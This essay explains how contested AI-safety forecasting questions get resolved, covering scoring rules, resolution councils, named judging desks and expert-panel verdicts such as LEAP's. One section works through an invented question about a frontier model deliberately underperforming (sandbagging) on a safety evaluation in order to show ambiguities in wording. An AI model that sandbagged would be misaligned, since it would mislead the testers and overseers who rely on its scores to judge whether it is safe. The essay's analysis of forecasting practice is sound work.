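# How contested judgements in AI safety forecasts are resolved: named desks, panels, objection windows and default outcomes

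## Which questions do written resolution criteria leave open?

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded so that people can put a probability on each possible answer and later find out how well they judged. A typical example is whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022, which Metaculus, a forecasting website with thousands of users, offers as a model. The resolution criteria, a longer text below the headline, give the conditions for each outcome. Users enter probabilities until the question closes. Someone then makes an official decision about the outcome, called the resolution, and nobody can score a forecast or pay a bet before then.

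Resolving a question about the price of oil takes a minute. Questions about AI safety are harder to resolve because the events people most want to forecast often involve a model's intentions, how general its abilities are, or the standing of whoever tested it. A residual judgement is a decision that the criteria and the known facts together leave open. Careful drafting reduces the number of residual judgements but doesn't eliminate them.

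Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but it asks users directly for a probability and publishes a median of their answers, with more weight on recent ones. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares with real or play money. If a share that pays $1 on Yes sells for 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders and Metaculus users both depend on whoever resolves the question. If the resolution is mistaken, a trader can lose money, and a Metaculus user can lose points and have a worse track record.

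A common way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to Yes, subtract 1 if the answer was Yes or 0 if it was No, and square the result. Over many questions, average the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, f the forecast and o the outcome. Lower scores are better. According to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the range is from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The original 1950 version had a range twice as wide, according to the explainer *Scoring rules*, so old scores should be interpreted with care.

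Suppose Ana gives an event 20% and Ben gives it 60%. If the question resolves Yes, Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. If it resolves No, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.36. When the facts are unclear, the resolver's decision determines which of them scores better.

These swings are large compared with the differences that people use scores to detect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran several language models on 1,499 questions about late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a gap of 0.015. Changing one question's resolution from No to Yes shifts the difference between Ana's and Ben's scores on that question by 0.80, which shifts the difference between their averages over a hundred questions by 0.008. Two such changes would shift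 it by 0.016, more than the gap between the two models. Over 1,499 questions, the same two changes would shift it by only about 0.001.

The Brier score is also what statisticians call a "proper" rule, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting her real belief. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts proper rules with a naive one, under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she can expect a naive score of 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, she can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

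A forecast expresses a belief about how the question will be resolved, which can differ from the forecaster's belief about the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening, but that the resolver is only half likely to accept the evidence if it does. Her best forecast is 30%, and anyone who reads that as her probability for the event will get half her actual estimate. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) lists three problems with an arbiter whose decisions are hard to predict: forecasters must predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event, cautious forecasters stay away, and those who came because the subject interested them lose interest. Gil adds that these problems are small when the arbiter is trustworthy and the spirit of the question is clear.

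### Where careful wording runs out

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, since they fix what forecasters are predicting and the terms on which they accept a score. The site's administrators follow the written text wherever they can, to be fair to forecasters. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus therefore advises question writers to define every term, consider edge cases, name a substitute in case a data source disappears, and think about how the criteria would apply if something unexpected happened.

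The guidelines also include a test that Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Under this test, a genuine clairvoyant should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had come true. One of the questions that Metaculus lists as having difficulty passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant could read every output the model will ever produce and still need to be told what counts as a goal and how to tell a supplied goal from an unsupplied one. Metaculus sensibly suggests breaking such a theme into several specific, testable propositions, though each is then a proxy for what people wanted to know.

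Metaculus concedes that most questions, including very well-crafted ones, can't give directions for every possible outcome, so even a carefully written question can fail. Sometimes the writer misses something that has already happened. One Metaculus question was whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but the author hadn't known. The administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous, and nobody got a score.

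Bosse and colleagues put the historical share of Metaculus questions that were annulled, or cancelled without being scored, at about 8%. They estimate a rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) for their own questions, which language models wrote and other language models screened. Only questions with the top mark for freedom from ambiguity passed the screening, but outside forecasters still rated 12 of 149 questions ambiguous or otherwise flawed. When an expert resolved a random sample of 100 by hand, three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the named sources didn't publish the relevant figures.

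Both rates understate how much judgement resolution requires. They count only the questions that somebody gave up on, and leave out those where an administrator chose a reasonable reading. They also come from a broad mix of subjects. The 1,499 questions covered regulation, markets, court cases, hurricanes and similar topics, where the usual problem is a missing data source. Questions that depend on whether a model meant to do something should be harder to resolve, but neither rate measures that.

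Gil separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose criteria are clear but don't match what the question was meant to settle. His ambiguous case is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, the parties found that they had not agreed on the meaning of "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" (one candidate was a test kitchen that gave the meat away). They appointed an arbiter, who was privately unsure afterwards whether the ruling was correct. The misaligned case is a betting contract on a North Korean missile launch that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the Department declined to confirm the details because it treated them as intelligence, and the exchange resolved the contract as No.

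Making the wording more precise to fix the first problem tends to cause the second. If the bettors had agreed to go by the listings in one restaurant guide, they would have been betting on what that guide would list.

The most useful classification of the questions that written criteria leave open comes from the founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, who described four kinds. Terraform and Goldhaber introduced the council in 2019, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, as a group of AI researchers who would volunteer their judgement on such questions.

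Written criteria can leave open counterfactual questions, which concern what would have happened. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicted that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, would very plausibly have achieved this, but as far as the founders knew, nobody had bothered to try. On a strict reading the forecast was wrong, so a shrewd forecaster would have focused on guessing who might take up Othello, which is less interesting than what the technology could do. The founders proposed asking instead whether the experiment would seem more than 95% certain to succeed if someone ran it with 2020 technology and a stated budget. Experts have to judge this because no event can settle it.

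Similarity questions arise when researchers move from the benchmark named in a forecast to a newer one. Someone must then decide whether a score on the new benchmark is as good as the old target. The founders gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. If later systems train on a new version of the game, someone must decide whether their performance is comparable.

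Definition questions arise when the facts are known but it is unclear whether a term in the criteria applies to them. For example, criteria can leave open how much engineers can build into a system before it contains "hard-coded domain knowledge", or how many intermediate rewards they can add to guide it towards good play before it no longer learns "from first principles".

Valuation questions call for an assessment. The founders wanted to forecast how plausible a research agenda called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) would look in three years. IDA is a scheme for training an AI system to imitate a slower team, made up of a human and copies of the system's earlier version, and then repeating the process. Forecasters could specify a long list of experiments and outcomes, or they could name an evaluator and forecast that person's opinion. The founders stressed that the second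 option requires that studying the research remain an easier way to forecast the answer than studying the evaluator.

Better drafting can make definitions much clearer. The same project included an AI Forecasting Dictionary, an open set of standard meanings that question writers could cite. Better drafting helps much less with the other open questions, because a definition can't establish what an experiment that nobody ran would have shown, or whether an agenda is plausible.

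### Rules first or principles later

If some judgements will remain whatever the wording, a question writer can try to settle the details in advance or leave them to be worked out as cases come up. David Manheim, in *Systematizing Epistemics*, compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting standards rely on detailed rules written in advance, while international standards rely on a few principles, such as consistency, full disclosure and good faith, and on procedures for working out the details as cases come up. Rules are easy to check but also easy to exploit, because a loophole works until someone writes a rule against it. Principles are harder to exploit but leave more grey area. For example, a speed camera can enforce a speed limit, which is a rule, but not a ban on unsafe driving, which is a principle.

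Manheim gives two reasons for preferring rules: predictability and distrust of the people who will decide later. He argues that rules still require trust, because writing everything down in advance only moves it from the person who applies the rules to the person who drafts them.

Manheim argues that forecasters want fixed rules, while the people who read the forecasts, including whoever paid for them, want an answer to the question they had in mind. A question meant to be about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could become a forecast of how fast governments rolled out tests, because only tested cases were counted. He proposes that writers state a question's purpose alongside its criteria, and that resolvers use that purpose when the wording doesn't settle the answer. If a data source shuts down and its operators recommend a replacement, the resolver should use the replacement,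 because the question was meant to forecast events in the world and the source was only a way to measure them.

A commenter under the post objected that this does forecasters more harm than good. Readers might occasionally get a more correct answer, but everyone would have to forecast without knowing how the resolver would see things. The commenter had become much less comfortable with Polymarket, a prediction market, after it had, in their view, changed the criteria of a US election market while people held positions. They also couldn't see what would change at Metaculus, already a rule-bound site, except that the spirit of a question would take precedence over the letter whenever the two conflicted.

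Manheim conceded that there was no conclusive case for principles over rules, and that the harm from ambiguity can outweigh the gain in fidelity. He also agreed that a question's spirit should override its letter when the two conflict, but he had mostly not argued for this in the post because he thought the claim was under-specified. He made narrower claims, including that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous and change nothing when the wording is clear. He still thought it a mistake to rely entirely on the drafting stage for long-term questions whose outlines nobody can yet see.

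Manheim gave the example of a gun-control bill. The question "Will Democrats pass H.R.2280 and receive 51 votes in the Senate" is precise, but it resolves No if the Senate folds the text into another bill or if a moderate Republican's adapted version passes instead. Asking whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280" is vaguer and harder to resolve, but when that question goes wrong, the result is closer to what people care about. Manheim admitted that the precise version was the better one to post under Metaculus's existing practice.

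The commenter's last and best point was that wording that is clear to one reader isn't clear to another. The commenter cited a Metaculus question that its author found completely unambiguous and another forecaster did not. Manheim's compromise works only once somebody has decided whether the wording is clear, and that decision is itself a residual judgement. It will rarely cause trouble among a few like-minded people, but it will in a crowd of strangers with points or money at stake, and there the commenter seems right to focus on the loss of predictability. For questions that run for several years in a field whose vocabulary changes as fast as AI's, Manheim's worry about early rules is stronger than the commenter's objection.

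### An invented question and three awkward facts

The following question is invented, and so are the facts that go with it.

> Before 2028, will a frontier developer or recognised independent auditor report that a frontier model deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation without being told to?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. A safety evaluation is a test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on such a test, and it worries researchers because a low score is often the evidence that a model is safe to release. The question looks reasonable because it has a deadline, specifies whose statement counts, and excludes the trivial case in which a tester tells the model to fail.

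Suppose that in 2027 a little-known audit firm publishes a report saying that a frontier model's test results are "consistent with" deliberate underperformance. Suppose also that the model's training data contained text about AI systems that hold back on tests.

The auditors' phrase leaves it unclear whether the "report that" condition is met. Low scores are consistent with sandbagging, but also with a badly written prompt or a model that can't do the task. On a strict reading, the auditors have reported a pattern but not its cause, so the answer is No. A more lenient reader will reply that careful scientists seldom go further than this when they write about a model's intentions, and that the strict reading makes a Yes almost impossible. The dispute arises because the question sets no standard of evidence for "deliberately". It is unclear whether it would be enough for the model to have written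 out a plan to fail, or for its score to have jumped after a little extra training. Judging whether the model underperformed also requires estimating how well it would have done if it had tried.

Because the firm is obscure, it is unclear whether it counts as "recognised". A government, other auditors and the developers themselves might disagree. The answer may also depend on when the firm is judged. If the report makes headlines, the firm will be well known by the time anyone resolves the question, but only because of that report. The other route in the question is also ambiguous. If the developer posts a reply that accepts the finding, a resolver has to decide whether the developer has now "reported" it.

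The training data makes the words "without being told to" ambiguous. Telling ordinarily means giving an instruction, and no one instructed this model to fail. But it may have picked up the behaviour from the documents, and a reader could fairly hold that a model copying behaviour from its training data was in effect told to, or wasn't acting deliberately at all. If exposure to such text counts as telling, hardly any frontier model could qualify, and the question could almost never resolve Yes, because developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people discuss sandbagging freely.

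The question resolves Yes only if all three disputes are decided leniently. A forecaster who knew all these facts, gave each dispute even odds and treated the three as independent would put Yes at one in eight, and none of that uncertainty would be about AI. If the question resolves No, Ana's 20% forecast scores better than Ben's 60%, even if Ben understood the models better than she did.

The writer could have settled all three disputes with stricter rules, by demanding an unhedged statement that the model sandbagged, attaching a list of approved auditors, and limiting "told" to instructions in the prompt. The question would then resolve No, even if every specialist who read the report were convinced, as in the North Korean missile case. A list of auditors from 2026 would also leave out any good firm founded in 2027. A statement of purpose would help with only one of the disputes. If the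 writer had added that the aim was to learn whether models hide abilities from their testers of their own accord, an obscure auditor would be acceptable as long as its work was sound, though someone would have to judge the work. The training data would still be open to argument, because "of their own accord" is hardly clearer than "without being told to". The purpose wouldn't help with "consistent with" either, because knowing what the writer wanted to find out doesn't establish how much proof she would have accepted.

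## Who decides, and what does naming the decider in advance achieve?

The sandbagging question didn't specify who would settle a dispute over its wording. Its writer could have named a desk, meaning a person or a small standing team, to make any judgements the wording left open. If forecasters know who sits on a named desk, they can look up its earlier rulings before they make a forecast, and decline to take part if they don't trust it.

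It is also easier to choose a judge fairly before anyone knows the facts. The bettors who disagreed about what counts as a restaurant chose their judge late, when each side could already tell which rulings would favour it. If they had chosen at the outset, neither side would have had much reason to prefer one honest expert to another.

News organisations have long used named decision desks to call elections. Each desk is a small team of analysts who study the returns and declare a winner, often well before officials finish counting. People act on the call because they know the team's record and because the final count will soon expose a mistake. The criteria for Metaculus election questions can similarly allow a question to be resolved on the first call and re-resolved if the final results contradict it. A desk that rules on AI safety usually has no such check. There will be no official count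 of which models sandbagged, so a mistaken ruling may never be corrected.

### Staff, authors and councils

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a public question. They must follow the written criteria, which override the background text on the same page if the two conflict. Administrators can replace a data source that has become useless, clarify an open question, and reverse a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time. Metaculus demands stronger evidence from users who first raise a problem after the question has closed. Volunteer moderators elected by users mediate disputes about resolutions but don't decide them.

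Metaculus's guidelines for question writers say that it rejects any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify more. The policy makes sense for a site with a great many questions, but it works against the ones that most need an expert, because nobody could read a technical audit of a frontier model and form a view of it in 15 minutes.

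The guidelines also forbid writers to give themselves, or any other user, the authority to resolve a question. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a question's author normally resolves it, though moderators can step in. The author knows best what she meant, which helps when the wording is loose. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) names Manifold as one of the platforms that have experimented with under-specified questions. But an author who has bet on her own question gains from one of the answers, and one who has lost interest in the site may not come back to resolve it. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on events for real money, keeps the decision in-house, as Metaculus does.

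Metaculus can make an exception to its rule about authority for a question that it thinks could rank in the top 1% on the site for impact. It can assign the question a Resolution Council of one or more people, who are identified in the criteria, and the question then resolves on their authority. The members must choose the outcome that best fits the question and its criteria, and can't substitute a question they like better. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement. Its description of the councils includes no duty to publish reasons.

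Metaculus uses these councils to make Ambiguous resolutions less likely on important questions. This helps when the facts are clear only to a specialist. But when the evidence is balanced, an expert has no better basis for deciding than an administrator, and a council that feels obliged to pick a side will give some forecasters a bad score on an essentially arbitrary decision.

### The council of 2019

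The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, who listed the four kinds of question that written criteria leave open, also worked out in some detail how a desk of AI experts might operate. Parallel, a small forecasting company, ran the council with a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Any forecasting project could ask the council for a ruling.

The founders wanted at least five members at first and possibly twenty or more later. Each needed a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and together they were to represent a range of organisations and of fields such as reinforcement learning, language processing and safety. They also had to understand forecasting well enough to know that a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. Members would sign a public pledge to answer to the best of their ability on a date fixed in advance,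 then meet and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to justify their votes. Their names would be public, but the founders considered holding the meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

A project that wanted a ruling filled in a form with the exact text of its request, the date by which it needed a verdict and the name of a contact. Parallel promised to reply within a week on whether the council could take the request and when it would decide. If there were too many requests, Parallel chose among them. It could also do its own research and write a briefing for the council members. Projects were told on the form to show forecasters the exact text of the request, so that forecasters and judges would work from the same wording.

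The council expected to take a batch of questions about once a quarter. For each batch, a member would spend an hour on an initial evaluation and two hours settling the resolutions, and the founders allowed another two to six hours for overhead. Five members would therefore spend 25 to 45 hours in total on a batch, for a symbolic fee. Metaculus administrators, at 15 minutes a question, could resolve 100 to 180 questions in that time. The council's plan is practical for a few dozen important questions a year, and only if the experts are more or less volunteers.

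Parallel planned to add each verdict to its AI Forecasting Dictionary to guide later cases. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) describes a scheme in which a question writer tags a question with a numbered version of the dictionary, much as a programmer specifies the version of a software package. A new verdict could then sharpen a definition for future questions without changing the terms for people who had already made forecasts.

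This is a good idea, but it fits badly with the rule that members needn't explain themselves. Suppose the council had resolved the sandbagging question as No. The next question writer would want to know whether the members thought the evidence too weak, the auditor too obscure, or the training data equivalent to an instruction. Without an explanation, she couldn't use the decision to improve her own wording. Courts can rely on precedent because judges write down their reasons.

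It is unclear whether the council ever issued a verdict, or when and why it stopped. The founders announced a public database of verdicts and requests, but they also described the first round as experimental and expected it to last about a year. The latest release of the dictionary is version 0.3.0, with a copyright date of 2019, although Parallel had illustrated its tagging system with imaginary versions 1.0.4 and 2. Sempere describes a pattern in which forecasting projects end when the person who started them moves on, and gives Replication Markets and Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament as examples. The 2019 council may have ended the same way, but this is a guess, since Sempere doesn't mention it.

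By 2023 the idea of a "resolution council" had returned. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions, and the compilers worded many of them to resolve on such a council's judgement, though they had no council available. They wrote that the wording would make questions more resolvable if somebody had a council willing to do the work, which suggests that the 2019 council was no longer an option.

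Unlike the earlier council, the proposed one would have had to estimate many numbers that nobody reliably publishes, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run to date. One question was about the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models. The compilers expected that China wouldn't disclose the figure and that its mixed economy would blur what counts as government money, so they left the council to make a best guess in good faith. Another question was about the proportion of leading AI developers that would have internal controls to prevent one person or group from deploying an advanced system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful or illegal. To answer it, the council would have needed access to the companies as well as good judgement. A symbolic fee wouldn't pay for a council like this, because its work is closer to that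 of a small research institute than a jury.

The compilers also wanted to know how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, and from still larger ones, but they noticed that no council could usefully resolve this question. A council could announce a figure, they wrote, but this would rather defeat the point, because its members wouldn't necessarily have more information than the forecasters. Sempere has a related complaint that questions about what another group will predict add layers of indirection and more administrative work. A desk is worth having if its members will know something at resolution that forecasters didn't know when they made their forecasts, but on the takeover question they would only have another opinion.

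### Is a desk worth the trouble?

The strongest argument for a desk is expertise. Someone who has built safety evaluations can distinguish a model that refuses to perform a task from one that never understood it, and can ask the auditors questions that would show which it was. Consistency is another advantage, since the same people will tend to interpret "deliberately" the same way in October as in March.

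How quickly a dispute is resolved depends on who decides it. A single specialist on call can rule within days of a report, but a council that meets quarterly may take three months to consider it. Naming the deciders also provides less accountability than it seems to. The 2019 council would have published its members' names, but if it gave no reasons for its vote and nobody could attribute comments made at the meeting, critics would have had little basis for holding any one member accountable. Projects could also make private requests for internal use, and these didn't appear in the public database.

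Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the field is small. Anyone expert enough to judge whether a frontier model sandbagged has quite possibly worked for the developer, competed with the auditor or taken a grant from someone with a stake in the answer. Forecasting platforms have ties to the field too. Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. This isn't evidence that anyone has biased a resolution, but a forecaster who lost points on a close call could easily suspect bias.

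The 2019 founders' remedy was to recruit from many organisations, which prevents any one employer from controlling the vote but makes it likelier that some member works for the company a question concerns. If that member steps aside, a council of five drops to four and can tie, so the rules should name a substitute from the start. Banning members from forecasting the questions they resolve would remove another conflict with almost no drawback. Neither rule addresses members' concern for their own reputations. Researchers who have warned about sandbagging for years, or called the worry overblown, would like to be proved right. Excluding them all would leave a desk of people who had never thought hard about the subject. It seems better to let them serve, publish their views alongside their names, and make sure they don't all lean the same way.

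Some panel members will also probably leave before a question that runs until 2035 is resolved. Sempere observes that hobbyist forecasters drop out as their careers advance, because they lose more income by spending time on forecasting. A volunteer judge with a symbolic fee and a rising salary at an AI company would face the same pressure. Metaculus can appoint a replacement, but forecasters who studied the original member will then have their forecasts judged by someone else. It would help to name a successor in the criteria, or to appoint whoever holds a particular post, such as the head of a university's evaluation group, although the post may not exist by the time the question is resolved.

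The last weakness is that forecasters have to predict the judge's ruling as well as the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 60% likely and the desk never resolves Yes when the event didn't happen. If she expects the desk to reject sound evidence half the time, she should forecast 30%. If the desk's earlier rulings convince her that it accepts such evidence nine times in ten, she should forecast 54%, which is much closer to the 60% estimate readers wanted. A desk with a clear record therefore distorts forecasts less than an unknown one.

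The 2019 founders also mentioned that a large council could pick its voters at random for each verdict. This would stop forecasters from studying one or two individuals, and would spread the work. But the verdict would then depend partly on who was picked. If 12 of 20 members would vote Yes, a full vote would return Yes, but a random five would return No about 30% of the time. Published reasons seem a better remedy, because a forecaster who knows how the desk reasons can spend her time studying the models instead.

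### A desk for the sandbagging question

The writer of the sandbagging question could have named three people: a designer of safety evaluations, a machine learning academic, and someone with long experience of resolving forecasting questions.

Their expertise would help most in interpreting the auditors' phrase "consistent with". They could ask for the test records, find out which other explanations the auditors had ruled out, and check whether the model's score jumped after a little extra training. They might conclude that the firm had made a strong finding and described it too cautiously, or that it had found very little. They would still have to decide whether a strong finding, cautiously worded, meets the condition that someone "report" deliberate underperformance. This work would take days, so Metaculus, under its 15-minute policy, would accept the question only if it considered the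 question important enough.

They could settle which auditors counted as "recognised" before any report appeared, by keeping a list of those whose methods they considered sound and adding new firms as they emerged. The Open Philanthropy list says it would be valuable for a group to keep such a list of leading AI labs. Sempere points out that an upstart can overtake the labs on a fixed list, and that its author may overlook important Chinese ones. He and his colleagues instead counted any lab that in the past two years had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest so far. There is no comparable measure for auditors, so somebody would have to judge their work. If the desk had assessed the little-known firm in 2026, nobody could object later that the firm became recognised only because of its report.

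Technical knowledge helps much less in deciding whether a model that picked up sandbagging from its training data was "told" to do it. The desk's three members would have to choose a meaning, and they could do so in the question's first week. Metaculus considers clarifications most appropriate at that stage, when few forecasts depend on the old wording. If the desk had already ruled that only instructions count as telling, a forecaster who gave the other two disputes even odds would put the chance of Yes at one in four, up from one in eight. If it had ruled that training data counts too, she would put it at zero. Either way, she would no longer have to guess what "told" means. If the desk had been named but had left every decision to the end, she would have stayed at one in eight, unless she knew its members well enough to guess how they would rule.

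The writer would also need to specify what the three people vote on. The evaluation designer might find the evidence too weak but accept the auditor and the lenient reading of "told". The academic might object only to the auditor, and the experienced resolver only to the lenient reading of "told", because of the training data. If they vote on each dispute separately, the lenient side wins each by two to one and the question resolves Yes. If they vote once on the final answer, all three vote No, because each thinks one condition has failed. Unless the desk published its reasons, forecasters would see a unanimous No without learning that a majority had favoured Yes on every disputed point.

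## Can a panel's agreement stand in for the answer?

A desk has to work out what happened and decide how the question's wording applies to it. A question writer can avoid most of that work by having people forecast what a group will say. Instead of "Will AI progress be rapid by the end of 2030?", the writer asks "Will most of these experts say, at the end of 2030, that progress was rapid?" Under this method, called intersubjective resolution, the question resolves according to what a stated group of people says rather than a direct finding about the event. The second question will have an answer as long as the group still exists and somebody surveys it. How useful that answer is to someone who cared about the first question depends on how often the group is right and whether its members tend to be wrong together.

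### LEAP and its question about 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, uses this method for some of the questions it asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 the institute has sent the panel five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by the end of the third: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts who complete every survey get $2,000 a year, and they can also win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

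The institute invited experts from lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading models, think tank staff and similar groups, but those who responded differed from those invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that their results barely changed. Some imbalance of this kind may have little effect on a median forecast, but reweighting could turn a 49% vote into a majority, so anyone who writes a question around a panel's majority should specify whether the votes are weighted.

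Most LEAP questions can be resolved with outside data, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses. For a few, the institute will use the panel's own later answers. One of these gives three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but not transformative. In the "rapid" one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate" scenario is in between. The institute asked respondents to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

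The institute understandably didn't want to resolve this question itself. The scenarios run to more than three pages and cover topics from household robots to pop songs, and readers disagree even about the present. Some LEAP respondents thought the slow scenario had already come about in 2025. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, put the chance of that scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

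### The event, the verdict and the share

Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Bouchard noticed that respondents had been answering a different question, and the blogger titotal explained the problem in detail in December 2025. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say that progress was rapid. It described the answer in a footnote as something like the chance that the panel would declare progress rapid, and reported it in the main text as the chance that progress would be rapid.

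In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability for the verdict has to include both the cases where the panel is right and the cases where it is wrong:

P(verdict) = P(event) × P(verdict if event) + P(no event) × P(verdict if no event)

= 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

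She should therefore give a 36% chance of a yes verdict, although she believes the event itself has a 23% chance. A gap would appear even if she thought the panel was unbiased. If it made mistakes 10% of the time in either direction, she should give 28%. A panel has more chances to declare an unlikely event falsely than to miss it, so its errors usually push the forecast up.

Forecasters estimate the share of panellists who will say "rapid", and their best answer depends on how the institute will score it. The post's head counts don't quite match its percentages, so it is simpler to reuse the percentages and suppose that 90% of panellists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer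 would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. Forecasters filling in a long survey are unlikely to work this out.

The probability of a "rapid" verdict and the expected share of panellists saying "rapid" are both 36% here only because the example uses the same percentages for both. Suppose instead the forecaster is certain that 70% of panellists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 30% will if it isn't. The majority will then be right in either case, so her probability of a "rapid" verdict is the same as her probability of rapid progress, 23%. But she should expect 0.23 × 70% + 0.77 × 30%, or about 39%, of panellists to say "rapid".

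Readers also can't work backwards from the published figure to what the experts believed. If the experts expected a share of 90% under rapid progress and 20% otherwise, an answer of 23% would mean they thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. If they expected 90% and 5%, it would mean about 21%. Some of them probably also misread the institute's question. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted in a forum comment that he had.

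The institute corrected the text in three places. The report now gives the result as the average expert's estimate that 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate but much less interesting to a policymaker.

### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute's main defence is that it can score such questions. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, so if the institute had asked only for the chance of rapid progress, it would have no agreed way to tell who had forecast well. Ezra Karger, who leads the research with Murphy, also argued that forecasts of what the panel will say are useful in themselves. He gave titotal the example of Bob, who will stubbornly call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob can still honestly forecast what his peers will say, and researchers can reward him if he is accurate.

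The example does show that asking about other people can separate Bob's forecast from his own future vote, but his answer still combines his view of AI with his view of the panel. Suppose two people each say there is a 50% chance that the panel will declare progress rapid. One may think rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will recognise it if it happens. The other may have firm views about AI but expect the panel to answer at random. titotal is right that no single question can distinguish them.

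The proposed remedy is to ask for both kinds of forecast. Panellists would first give their probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each would be the panel's most common answer, and the percentage of the panel that would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The institute could score only the second and third answers, but most readers want to know the first. With all three, a reader could check whether an expert's low forecast for the verdict came from doubts about AI or about the panel.

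This would make a long survey longer, and people may take less care over an answer that nobody will score. The institute also objected that the error had little effect on any of the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but pointed out that only a handful of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers were especially likely to quote this one. Even the people who had designed the question easily mistook the figure for a probability, so adding a minute to the survey seems worthwhile.

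The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a clearer form of question than the institute had used before. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

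Here a majority makes the outcome a plain Yes or No, so respondents could give a meaningful probability. But the institute wrote in its heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. This again presents a forecast of a vote as a forecast of the event, and it leaves out the 20% chance that the vote never happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply, very roughly, a 40% chance of a majority by 2050.

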